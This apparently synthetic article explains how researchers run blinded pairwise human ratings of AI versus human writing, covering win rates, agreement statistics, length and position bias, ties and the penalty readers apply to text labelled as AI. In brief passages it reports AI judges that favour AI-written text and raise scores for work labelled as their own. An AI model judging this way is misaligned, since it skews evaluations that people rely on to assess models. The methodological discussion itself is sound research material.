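# Blinded Pairwise Human Rating of AI-Generated Text: Hidden Source, Attention Checks and Paid Rationales

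## What blinded pairwise rating measures

In blinded pairwise rating, a reader sees two texts side by side, with nothing to show who or what wrote them, and picks the better one. Statisticians used paired comparisons long before language models existed. Researchers now use blinded pairwise rating to find out whether readers prefer writing by AI models or by people, and which model's writing they like best.

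### The task

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, an experiment on AI imitations of famous authors, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers two excerpts of up to 450 words and asked, "Which response is better in terms of writing quality?" The instructions under the question were to consider how well the ideas flowed, how natural the writing was and how well it achieved its goals. Readers had to pick one excerpt (a forced choice), then explain their choice in two or three sentences (a rationale).

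In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, each grader received the client's request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Graders could declare ties, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. On Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, visitors write their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names straight after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not affect the rankings.

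*GDPval* used expert raters, people with professional training relevant to the text. Many studies instead recruit crowd raters through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. A researcher posts a task with a stated payment and conditions on who may take it, then approves or rejects each finished submission. Rejected work normally goes unpaid and lowers the worker's approval rating, which researchers can use to decide who may enter later studies. Chakrabarty and colleagues used both kinds of rater. They paid their Prolific readers about $15 an hour and admitted only people with a 100% acceptance rate.

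### Win rates and odds

The basic result is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose the AI text. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference. Some papers report odds, which are wins divided by losses, so a 60% win rate is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1.

Odds ratios are easier to misread. For one set of AI excerpts, Chakrabarty and colleagues report that expert readers preferred the AI's version of an author's style with an odds ratio of 8.16. Read as plain odds, 8.16 would mean a win rate of 89%, but the predicted win rate was 74%. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text (74 to 26, about 2.85) by the odds of choosing the human text (26 to 74, about 0.35). In a two-way choice, this is the same as squaring the first figure, which makes the preference look much stronger than it is.

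Counting ties as wins inflates a score. If the AI text wins 40 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 20, the two sides are even, but the AI text's "wins or ties" score is 60%. That score is not comparable to a win rate from a forced choice, where raters cannot choose a tie.

A win rate is also relative to an opponent. AI text can win 80% of the time because it is good or because the human text is bad. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, distinguishes selecting the best model from characterising how good that model is. Pairwise rating is suited to selecting the best model.

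### What the ratings are for

The most visible use of blinded pairwise rating is comparing AI work with human work. In *GDPval*, the strongest model of the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with work by experienced professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Both figures include ties, so they overstate how often graders preferred the model's work.

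On Arena the comparison is between models. No visitor sees every pair of models, so the site needs a way to turn scattered votes into one ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% win rate. A gap of 0.41 gives 60%, because e^0.41 is about 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a 60% win rate.

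Developers use the same formula in training. The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a preference dataset as storing a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score, then use those scores to train the main model. They can also skip the reward model and optimise the main model directly on the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, also covers this option. The same vote can be used for both ranking and training. Arena's *How It Works* says that visitors' votes shape the leaderboard and that the company shares some of their feedback with model developers.

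### Why people still do the judging

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for a replacement. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE counted the words and phrases a text shared with a human-written reference. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a text can resemble the reference but mean something else. The modern substitute is an AI judge, a language model instructed to score or compare texts.

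AI judges do well on some tasks. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human annotators labelled 100 stories for qualities such as completeness, genre and tone. The annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with their combined verdict 89.9% of the time. On the professional work in *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute and still recommend human experts.

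The trouble is worst when raters compare human text with AI text, as they do here. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model. All five chose GPT-4's description over the human one, in 77% to 95% of trials, while human judges chose it in 36%. The human figure is less certain because an early version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), called its human baseline preliminary and put it at 28%. The gap is over 40 points with either figure.

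Żatuchin's results suggest that using a judge model from a different company than the writing model would not help much, because the models seem to prefer similar text. After he adjusted for how much the judges as a group liked each model's text, and for how much each judge leaned towards AI text in general, models favoured their own writing by only about 2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

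Those models are old by now, but a newer comparison had a similar result. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while an AI judge rated the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490 on chess's Elo scale. The same judge was moderately good at telling whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55 with the experts) but struggled to judge the quality of the analysis. Fiction may be even harder for AI judges. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge's scores for surprise in human stories had almost no correlation with people's scores (a rank correlation of 0.01).

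Human raters are also needed because an AI judge's answer about what readers prefer is a prediction, and checking it requires asking readers.

### What can go wrong

Asking people brings problems of its own, and most of the design choices in these studies respond to one of three.

Readers who know that an AI wrote a text may mark it down for that reason alone, an effect known as the disclosure penalty. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) never told raters which texts came from a machine, citing psychological bias against AI writing. AI judges need blinding too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models assess sets of story constraints that carried no trace of anyone's style. The models raised their scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered them for sets labeled as another model's, whether or not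 the label was true.

When pay per task is fixed, the fastest way for raters to earn more per hour is to click without reading. These careless raters' choices do not depend on the texts, so they move the result towards 50%. Suppose attentive raters prefer the AI text 70% of the time and one rater in five picks at random. The observed win rate is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. The error is modest, but it is always towards 50% and can make a real preference look like indifference. A careless rater who always clicks on the left has the same effect if the AI text appears on each side equally often, and distorts the result much more if it does not. Attention checks are tests built into the task to catch such raters.

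Finally, a choice without a reason is hard to interpret. A win rate of 50% could mean that the texts are equally good, that half the readers strongly prefer each one, or that nobody was paying attention. A clear win can be ambiguous too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Written reasons can help by showing why a text lost, which win rates alone don't reveal. Using their graders' justifications, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow the instructions.

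### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if the same raters, or others like them, would make the same choices again, and valid if those choices reflect the quality the researcher asked about. Raters who always picked the longer text would be perfectly reliable, but their choices wouldn't measure which text was better written.

The usual measure of reliability between raters is kappa. It corrects for the fact that two people flipping coins would agree half the time:

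kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The chance level depends on how lopsided the choices are. If both raters choose the AI text 80% of the time, they will agree by chance on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. A raw agreement figure, like the 71% in *GDPval*, therefore means little without the chance level. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to groups of raters, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for rating scales and incomplete data.

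The win rate measures how often raters choose the AI text, and kappa measures how much they agree with each other beyond chance. If all raters choose the AI text in the same half of the pairs and the human text in the other half, the win rate is 50% and kappa is 1. A low kappa can come from careless raters or from differences in taste.

Reliability also depends on whether one person gives the same answer twice, which kappa does not capture. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters judged harm rather than writing, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

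Validity is harder to quantify, partly because small changes in the question can change the answer. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed 100 annotators pairs of answers, one from an AI model and one from a real user of an online platform, and asked which seemed more human and which they would rather like or endorse. Annotators judged the AI's direct answers less human in 93.3% of comparisons but gave them 60.4% of the preference votes. Asking both questions on one screen may have influenced the replies, but a study that inferred preference from how human the answers seemed would have picked the wrong winner.

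The clearest case of reliable ratings with doubtful validity comes from scores on a five-point scale rather than pairwise choices. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalyzed 1,600 news summaries, written by sixteen computer systems, that three experts and five crowd raters had each scored. The crowd raters were consistent, with one rater's scores correlating at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the crowd's average barely correlated with the experts' (0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality being scored). Which system wrote a summary made a clear difference to its expert scores but no detectable difference to its crowd scores. The crowd scores therefore could not have shown which system was best, and a reliability check would not have revealed the problem.

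Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The experts scored in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowd raters worked alone in a single round. This difference in procedure may explain the gap as much as differences between the raters do.

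## Building the pairs and wording the question

### One text at a time or two together

Scoring each text on a five-point scale, as Narayanan's raters did, used to be the most common way to evaluate computer-written text. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk workers to judge stories, puns, metaphors and similar text. Workers scored texts on a five-point scale in 24 of the papers and ranked two or more texts in 23. Thirty-five papers did not report what the workers earned, 32 did not report what qualifications they needed, and 14 did not even report the number of raters.

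Karpinska and colleagues then tested the usual design. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a user, and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write a story for each prompt. They cut every story at the end of a sentence so that none ran past 150 words. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Some workers saw only human stories, some saw only GPT-2's, and some saw both stories for a prompt on one screen. Three English teachers also scored the human stories and, a week later, GPT-2's. Nobody told the workers or the teachers that a machine had written some of the stories.

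| Raters and set-up | Stories by | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | People (range over three days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both stories together | People | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both stories together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
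| Teachers, one story at a time | People | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Many of GPT-2's stories stopped following the prompt almost immediately. Workers who saw them alone still scored them 3.44 for relevance, about the same as the 3.46 that one day's workers gave the human stories. When workers saw both stories together, the gap was 0.79 points. The researchers attribute this to people adjusting their scale to what they are reading, so a worker who sees only incoherent stories scores more generously.

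Showing the stories together did not make workers agree. Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-2's stories ran from 0.02 to 0.11 when workers saw them alone and from −0.04 to 0.10 when they saw them beside human stories. The gap between GPT-2 and human writers still showed up because each average pooled 600 ratings, which cancels out a lot of noise. The side-by-side design could show which writer was better overall, but three workers' scores were a poor measure of any single story.

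The teachers separated the two kinds of story without seeing them together. They agreed fairly well on whether GPT-2's stories were relevant (an alpha of 0.54), but not at all on which stories were likable (−0.01 for the human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's). The comparison with the workers is imperfect, though, because every teacher read both sets and most workers saw only one. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and that seeing the human story alongside would have helped. When two of them discussed 60 disputed cases, one or the other changed their earlier score about 20% of the time, and they ended up agreeing on 80% of the cases.

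This experiment could test the rating method because human stories were clearly better than GPT-2's, so a method that couldn't show this was a bad one. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that by 2025 expert readers could prefer the AI's version. A researcher comparing people with a current model therefore doesn't know in advance who should win, and can't use the result to check the method.

The workers who saw two stories together still scored each one, but later work with stronger models gives some support for asking raters to choose between texts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two AI answers for helpfulness and then say which was better. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the choice picked up differences that the five-point scale missed. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues,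 2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Raters agreed slightly more when choosing between answers (a kappa of 0.54) than when scoring them singly (0.49), and most of those interviewed found choosing easier. The difference in kappa is too small to be strong evidence, especially since the two tasks offered different sets of options.

Averaging scores from such scales also treats every step as equal. Raters may not see the steps that way, and *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* proves that the averages can then reverse their true preference. Suppose one writer's two stories score 5 and 2, and another's score 4 and 4. The second writer has the higher average (4 against 3.5). But raters would prefer the first writer if they find a "5" story far better than a "4" and see little difference between the lower scores.

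### Matching the prompt, topic and length

Two texts in a pair should answer the same prompt, or readers may choose the subject they like more. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with access to an AI chatbot, some of them after a warning that detection software would scan the result. Each pair had one piece by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, matched by the side they argued as well as by topic. Both groups had a target of 200 to 400 words, and their pieces averaged 278 and 275 words.

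Length needs this care because it can outweigh correctness. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The answers were correct, contained factual errors of varying seriousness, or contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner, and each kind was written at about 100 words and about 50. Raters compared every version with every other, and the researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings. Elo uses the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry model but on a different scale. Answers start at 1000, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, with a tie counting as half a win.

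The 377 Mechanical Turk workers gave long answers with about three major factual errors a rating of 1025 and short correct answers 970, so the wrong answer has an expected score of 58% against the right one. They gave long correct answers 1091, an expected score of only 59% against the long wrong ones. A panel of 20 people with master's degrees did better, rating the short correct answers (1029) well above the long wrong ones (892), but they judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are rough.

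The evidence that people reward polish over correctness is weaker. Workers were nearly indifferent, rating fluent answers with major errors at 1025 and correct answers with bad grammar at 1015. The experts strongly preferred the correct answers with bad grammar (1108 against 892). GPT-4, acting as a judge, did penalize bad grammar more than false claims.

Newer results suggest that people do not like length for its own sake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model lengthen answers to 100 real questions without changing anything else, then shorten the longer versions so that both texts in each pair had been rewritten. Three Prolific raters judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. They preferred versions with added jargon even less often (20.9%). *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports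 that graduate raters scored wordier rewrites as equivalent to the originals for accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality.

Raters still show a small preference for longer text in ordinary comparisons, where content isn't controlled. Watts and colleagues found that this preference grew with the length gap until the gap passed 100 words, then shrank. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language preference data, raters similarly tended to prefer longer answers when the gap was moderate and shorter ones when it was large. In the data covered by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The most likely explanation is that longer answers often contain more content that readers want. Wu and Aji's 100-word answers had room for twice as much advice as their 50-word ones, while Bharadwaj's padded answers contained nothing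 new.

When the better text is also the longer one, a win rate can't show which quality readers responded to. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had this problem: the higher-quality text was also the longer one in 99.3% of its human comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated the weaker texts until they were longer than the better ones, and had 12 annotators judge again. If p₁ is the share of raters who choose the better text when it is longer, and p₂ is the share who choose it when it is shorter, then:

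length effect = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

quality effect = (p₁ + p₂) / 2 − 0.5

Suppose the better text wins 70% of the time when it is longer and 56% when it is shorter. Quality then adds 13 percentage points to an even split, and length adds or subtracts 7. The method assumes that regenerating a text changes only its length, which is rarely quite true. For example, a longer version may include more useful material.

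Researchers can match lengths by giving the human writers and the model the same word target before they start, then reporting the lengths they actually produced. Trimming afterwards is easier but changes what readers judge. Researchers who want opinions on a whole piece have to show all of it. Karpinska's stories stopped at 150 words whether or not they had finished, so nobody rated an ending. Tabach's judges saw 150-word previews and could click to read on, but in 76.3% of judgments they opened neither text in full.

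Matching also narrows what a study measures. If a model normally writes twice as much as a person, a length-matched study measures which writes better at the matched length, and the result may not hold for the model's usual output. Matching formatting has the same limitation. In a sample of existing preference data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters chose the answer laid out as a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was a list. Even careful length matching leaves other differences in style. In *Style over Substance* (2026), which shares its main title with Wu and Aji's paper but concerns descriptions of emotion, a predictor given only the texts' lengths and which systems wrote them scored 65.8 at guessing human preferences (chance is about 50), and still scored 64.4 on length-matched pairs.

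### Left and right

Raters may favour a text because of where it sits on the screen. Suppose readers have no real preference between the AI text and the human text, but 20% of raters always click left, and the AI text is on the left in 70% of pairs. The attentive 80% choose the AI text half the time, and the left-clickers choose it 70% of the time:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

With 1,000 judgments, a 54% win rate would pass an ordinary significance test, and the researcher would report a preference that doesn't exist. The error is the share of raters who always click left multiplied by how far the AI text's share of left placements is from 50%, here 0.2 × 20 points, or 4 points. If the AI text is on the left in exactly half the pairs, the win rate returns to 50% however many raters always click left. Those raters would still dilute a real preference, though.

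Measured position effects in human raters are mostly small and vary in direction. In their 2024 data, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with most of the difference among answers rated only "slightly better". Stronger models may have appeared second more often, which could explain the gap without rater bias. The separate helpfulness scores also favoured the second answer by a similar margin. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average preference of −0.003 across a larger set of 40,476 pairs, on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better), which is effectively no preference for either position. *Cheems* also reports no significant position preference among its human annotators.

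Watts and colleagues tested the effect of position more directly by showing 10% of their pairs again with the answers swapped. The verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Wu and Aji's paper is harder to use because it contradicts itself. They call the crowd workers almost unbiased about order in the introduction, but in the results section they describe a notable preference for the first answer among the workers and for the second among the experts.

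An average position bias near zero can hide individual raters who strongly favor opposite sides. In one task from *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), 346 crowd raters judged which of two texts was harder to read, and the analysis flagged six of them for position bias. One had chosen left 19 times and right 3 times, while another had chosen left 4 times and right 19 times. In a task with images, one rater clicked left 96 times and never clicked right.

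Flipping a coin to order each pair balances placement only on average. With 40 pairs, the split will be 24 to 16 or more uneven about 27% of the time. It is safer to fix the split at exactly half, or to show every pair in both orders, as Wu and Aji did. The order should also vary between raters. If everyone sees a given pair in the same order, nobody can separate the effect of position from the quality of those two texts.

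### Ties and strength of preference

Raters often choose a tie when they have the option. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters compared conversations with two AI systems and marked 39 of 96 comparisons as equally good. Some ties reflect a real judgment that the two are equal, but raters also use them to avoid thinking. Wang and colleagues removed the option from their 2024 study to make raters commit to a choice and look harder for differences. Even so, 22% of pairs were tied after they averaged several raters' answers.

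A tie can also mean either that both answers are equally good or that both are equally bad, and Watts and colleagues used one button for both. When both answers contained invented facts, human raters still picked a winner 53% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues gave raters a separate option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. This keeps those pairs out of the win rate without giving raters an easy way to avoid choosing between close answers.

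If raters can declare ties, researchers must decide how to count them. Suppose 100 comparisons produce 36 wins for the AI text, 24 for the human text and 40 ties. Dropping the ties gives the AI text a win rate of 60%, while counting each as half a win gives 56%. A forced choice should also give about 56% if raters who see no difference pick at random. Forced choice is simpler when the main result is a win rate, because nobody can change that result later by treating ties differently.

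Strength of preference recovers some of what forced choice loses. The scale in both of Wang's studies runs from "slightly better" through "better" to "much better" in each direction, so a rater who sees little difference can say so and still choose. The labels carry real information: in the 2024 data, 93.4% of the strong preferences went with a gap of three or four points between the answers' helpfulness scores. (How well each strength holds up when raters judge again is a matter for the analysis.)

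However, the labels don't mean the same thing to every rater. In the 2025 data, Wang and colleagues used one company's raters for general, science and coding questions and another's for questions in languages other than English. The first company's raters tended to answer "better", while the second's more often answered "slightly better". The researchers suspect a difference in training, although the multilingual questions may also have been easier, so the answers differed less. A study that uses two pools of raters should therefore compare which text they chose before comparing how strongly they preferred it.

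### One overall question or several

The wording of the question can also bias ratings. Wu and Aji point out that "the level of detail" was one of the criteria for judging answers in their study. Longer answers usually have more detail, so their raters' preference for length may partly reflect the instructions they were given. A question about writing quality should not mention detail, effort or thoroughness unless the researcher wants raters to reward them.

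As a remedy, Wu and Aji replaced the single verdict with separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgments a good deal but did little for the crowd workers'. Even when asked only about accuracy, the workers rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963), while experts rated them 787 and 1040. Splitting the question can't help raters who don't know, or don't check, whether a claim is true.

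Raters may also fail to keep the criteria separate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who reduced a list of criteria to a few general impressions and relied on length and the number of references. Five scores from such a rater are closer to one opinion than to five separate judgments. But narrow questions can produce better agreement when raters can find the answer in the text, as with the teachers who agreed about relevance but not likability.

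For comparing human and AI writing, one overall choice followed by a few narrower questions seems the best compromise. The overall choice supplies the win rate, and the narrower answers can help explain it. The overall choice comes first because a rater who has just scored grammar may treat grammar as the main criterion. Tabach put open-ended questions before scales in the writers' survey for a similar reason, citing research that structured scales can shape the answers that follow.

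### How many pairs per sitting

Researchers have set very different limits on the number of pairs each rater judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed three per study, *Rational Clarification* used 12, and Wu and Aji capped their workers at 20. Wu and Aji's experts took about 20 minutes to judge 10 pairs of short answers. Longer texts take much more time. Two 450-word excerpts take nearly four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so 12 such pairs would take about 45 minutes, not counting the time to write explanations.

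The direct evidence on fatigue is reassuring but limited. Tabach collected 1,999 judgments from 251 people, about eight each, on which of two pieces a human had written. Judges picked the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their session, 45.74% in the middle and 46.03% at the end. But the overall effect was only about four points from chance, and each third held fewer than 700 judgments, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. People finished only 76 of the 315 sessions they started, and those who got tired may have left.

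Giving each rater too few pairs is also a problem. Most of Karpinska's workers rated only one or two stories, while the teachers needed 10 to 20 to get used to the task. In some runs, a handful of workers supplied more than half the ratings. Karpinska and colleagues recommend practice items and a maximum number of items per worker. Pairs reduce the need for practice because the reader can compare the two texts, but the cap is still worth having, since without it a win rate from a hundred readers may mostly reflect the preferences of five.

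## Hiding who wrote the text

Researchers hide the source because readers judge the same words differently when they think an AI wrote them. To measure this disclosure penalty, researchers usually give everyone the same text, tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the label.

### How large the disclosure penalty is

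Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 of these experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants, between March 2023 and June 2024. They preregistered each one, recording the plan before collecting the data. In all but one, participants read a poem or story by ChatGPT. Some saw a line crediting an AI and others saw one crediting a person, usually "a participant in a prior study". *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross, reports that the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

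In much of the series, the researchers tried to shrink the penalty. They switched stories between first and third person, replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, and asked participants to judge objective quality instead of artistry. They also had participants first read an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Stories about aliens had a smaller penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment but had no clear effect in the repeats.

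The only experiment without ChatGPT's writing used prize-winning human stories, to check whether the penalty applied only to weak texts. An AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, and so did a label crediting a person who had used an AI model.

The 6.2% is the gap between an AI label and a human label. These experiments had no unlabelled group, so they can't measure how much either label changes readers' judgments compared with blind reading. They are also over two years old, and Michigan Ross calls it an open question whether the penalty will last as AI writing spreads.

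A newer experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no statistically significant differences in ratings between stories labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or left unlabeled. The researchers gave 300 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a line above it crediting a human writer, a line crediting Claude, or no line. They excluded 46 people, nearly all for forgetting the label. On the average of four 7-point ratings, stories scored 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

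The sample was too small to rule out a 6.2% penalty, which would be 0.29 points here. Ratings in the two labelled groups had a standard deviation of about 1.42, and the groups had 77 and 83 people. The standard error of the difference is therefore:

1.42 × √(1/77 + 1/83) ≈ 0.22

A true gap of 0.29 points is 1.3 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level needs an observed gap of about 1.96 standard errors. The experiment therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a penalty of this size. An 80% chance would take about 370 people per group. The observed gap was 0.20 points, a penalty of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 14% penalty to a 5% bonus. This result is consistent with both the average from the larger series and no penalty. Todasco and Cesare report that the design could detect medium effects but not small ones.

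Some readers also miss the label. In *Know Your Author*, 14% could not say who the label had credited. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI relationship advice above human advice whatever the label said, but 31% failed a recall check, and the researchers suspect that the label was too easy to overlook.

The kind of text also matters. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan rated the author of a text, were told that an AI had generated or edited some percentage of it, and then rated the author again. Trust and liking fell most for social and interpersonal writing, such as letters. People who rate the same author twice can see that only the stated use of AI has changed, which may encourage them to change their answers. The differences between kinds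 of writing are therefore probably more informative than the size of the falls.

### What labels do to a win rate

In a pairwise comparison, a small penalty for being labeled as AI can decide between two texts of similar quality. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of labels in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. They had Mechanical Turk workers compare human and AI versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, so that the AI text appeared as "Human Generated". The researchers collected 16,200 evaluations.

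*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used the same three conditions with literary writing. The human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the incident in 30 of those styles. Each of 556 people then compared five pairs, judging which version better matched the named style.

| AI win rate | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
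|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Haverals and Martin, matching a style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Both sets of raters shifted towards whichever text was labelled as human-written. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference as over 30%, which is a relative figure. In the rephrasing task, correct labels raised the human text's share from 48.8% to 64.8%, a gain of 16 percentage points, or about a third of the original share.

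The gap between correct and swapped labels is 32 to 37 points in Zhu's tasks and 14 in Haverals and Martin's. This may be because Haverals and Martin asked a narrower question, which gave raters something to check. In one exercise the writer had to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4 used it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human. Those numbers are small, but the human label didn't make people more likely to choose a text that broke the rule. Zhu's workers had less to go on, since the two texts were nearly tied without labels, and choosing by label is a quick way to finish a task.

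Each study has a flaw that affects what its figures mean. Zhu and colleagues asked the unlabelled group to guess which text was human before choosing the better one, so these workers knew that AI text was present. Haverals and Martin kept every mention of AI out of their blind condition, but their human label named Queneau. Some of the 14 points may be respect for a famous author. When they replaced the labels with neutral ones, the bias remained, but they ran that check only on AI judges. (The 13 AI models in the main experiment moved by 34 points, so a researcher who uses AI judges has even more reason to hide the source.)

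### Ratings and choices with a cost

A reader who marks down an AI story may still want to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans. Participants read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT wrote the story and let the other half believe that Brown did.

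The story stopped midway, and readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw then set the price. Readers who had offered at least that much paid the drawn price and read the ending, while the rest paid nothing and didn't get to read it. Readers had nothing to gain from understating their offers, because an offer affected only whether they got the ending, not the price.

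The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but barely changed how much money and work readers offered. The offers differed by 0.2 cents (1.1%) and 0.04 minutes of work (1.7%), and reading time fell by about 2%. None of these three differences was significant. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about as much money and work.

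The same label therefore affected stated ratings differently from choices that required giving something up, at least in this setting. The setting favoured AI, because everyone had already read half a story and may have wanted to know how it ended. People who avoid AI fiction would not have started it. The stakes were also tiny, and nobody else could see what a reader chose. But raters give up nothing when they choose a text, so their choices are more like the ratings in Abel and Johnson's study than the offers. A labelled comparison may well exaggerate how much a label changes what people do.

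### Raters who recognise AI writing

Readers can still work out the source of a text when its label is removed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. Half were by AI, and each of those shared its title and subtitle with a human article. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong on only one article, though they had received no training or feedback.

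Four other raters, who never used AI or used it only for tasks other than writing, judged the first 60 articles and did about as well as guessing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated. They were still confident, with an average rating of 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

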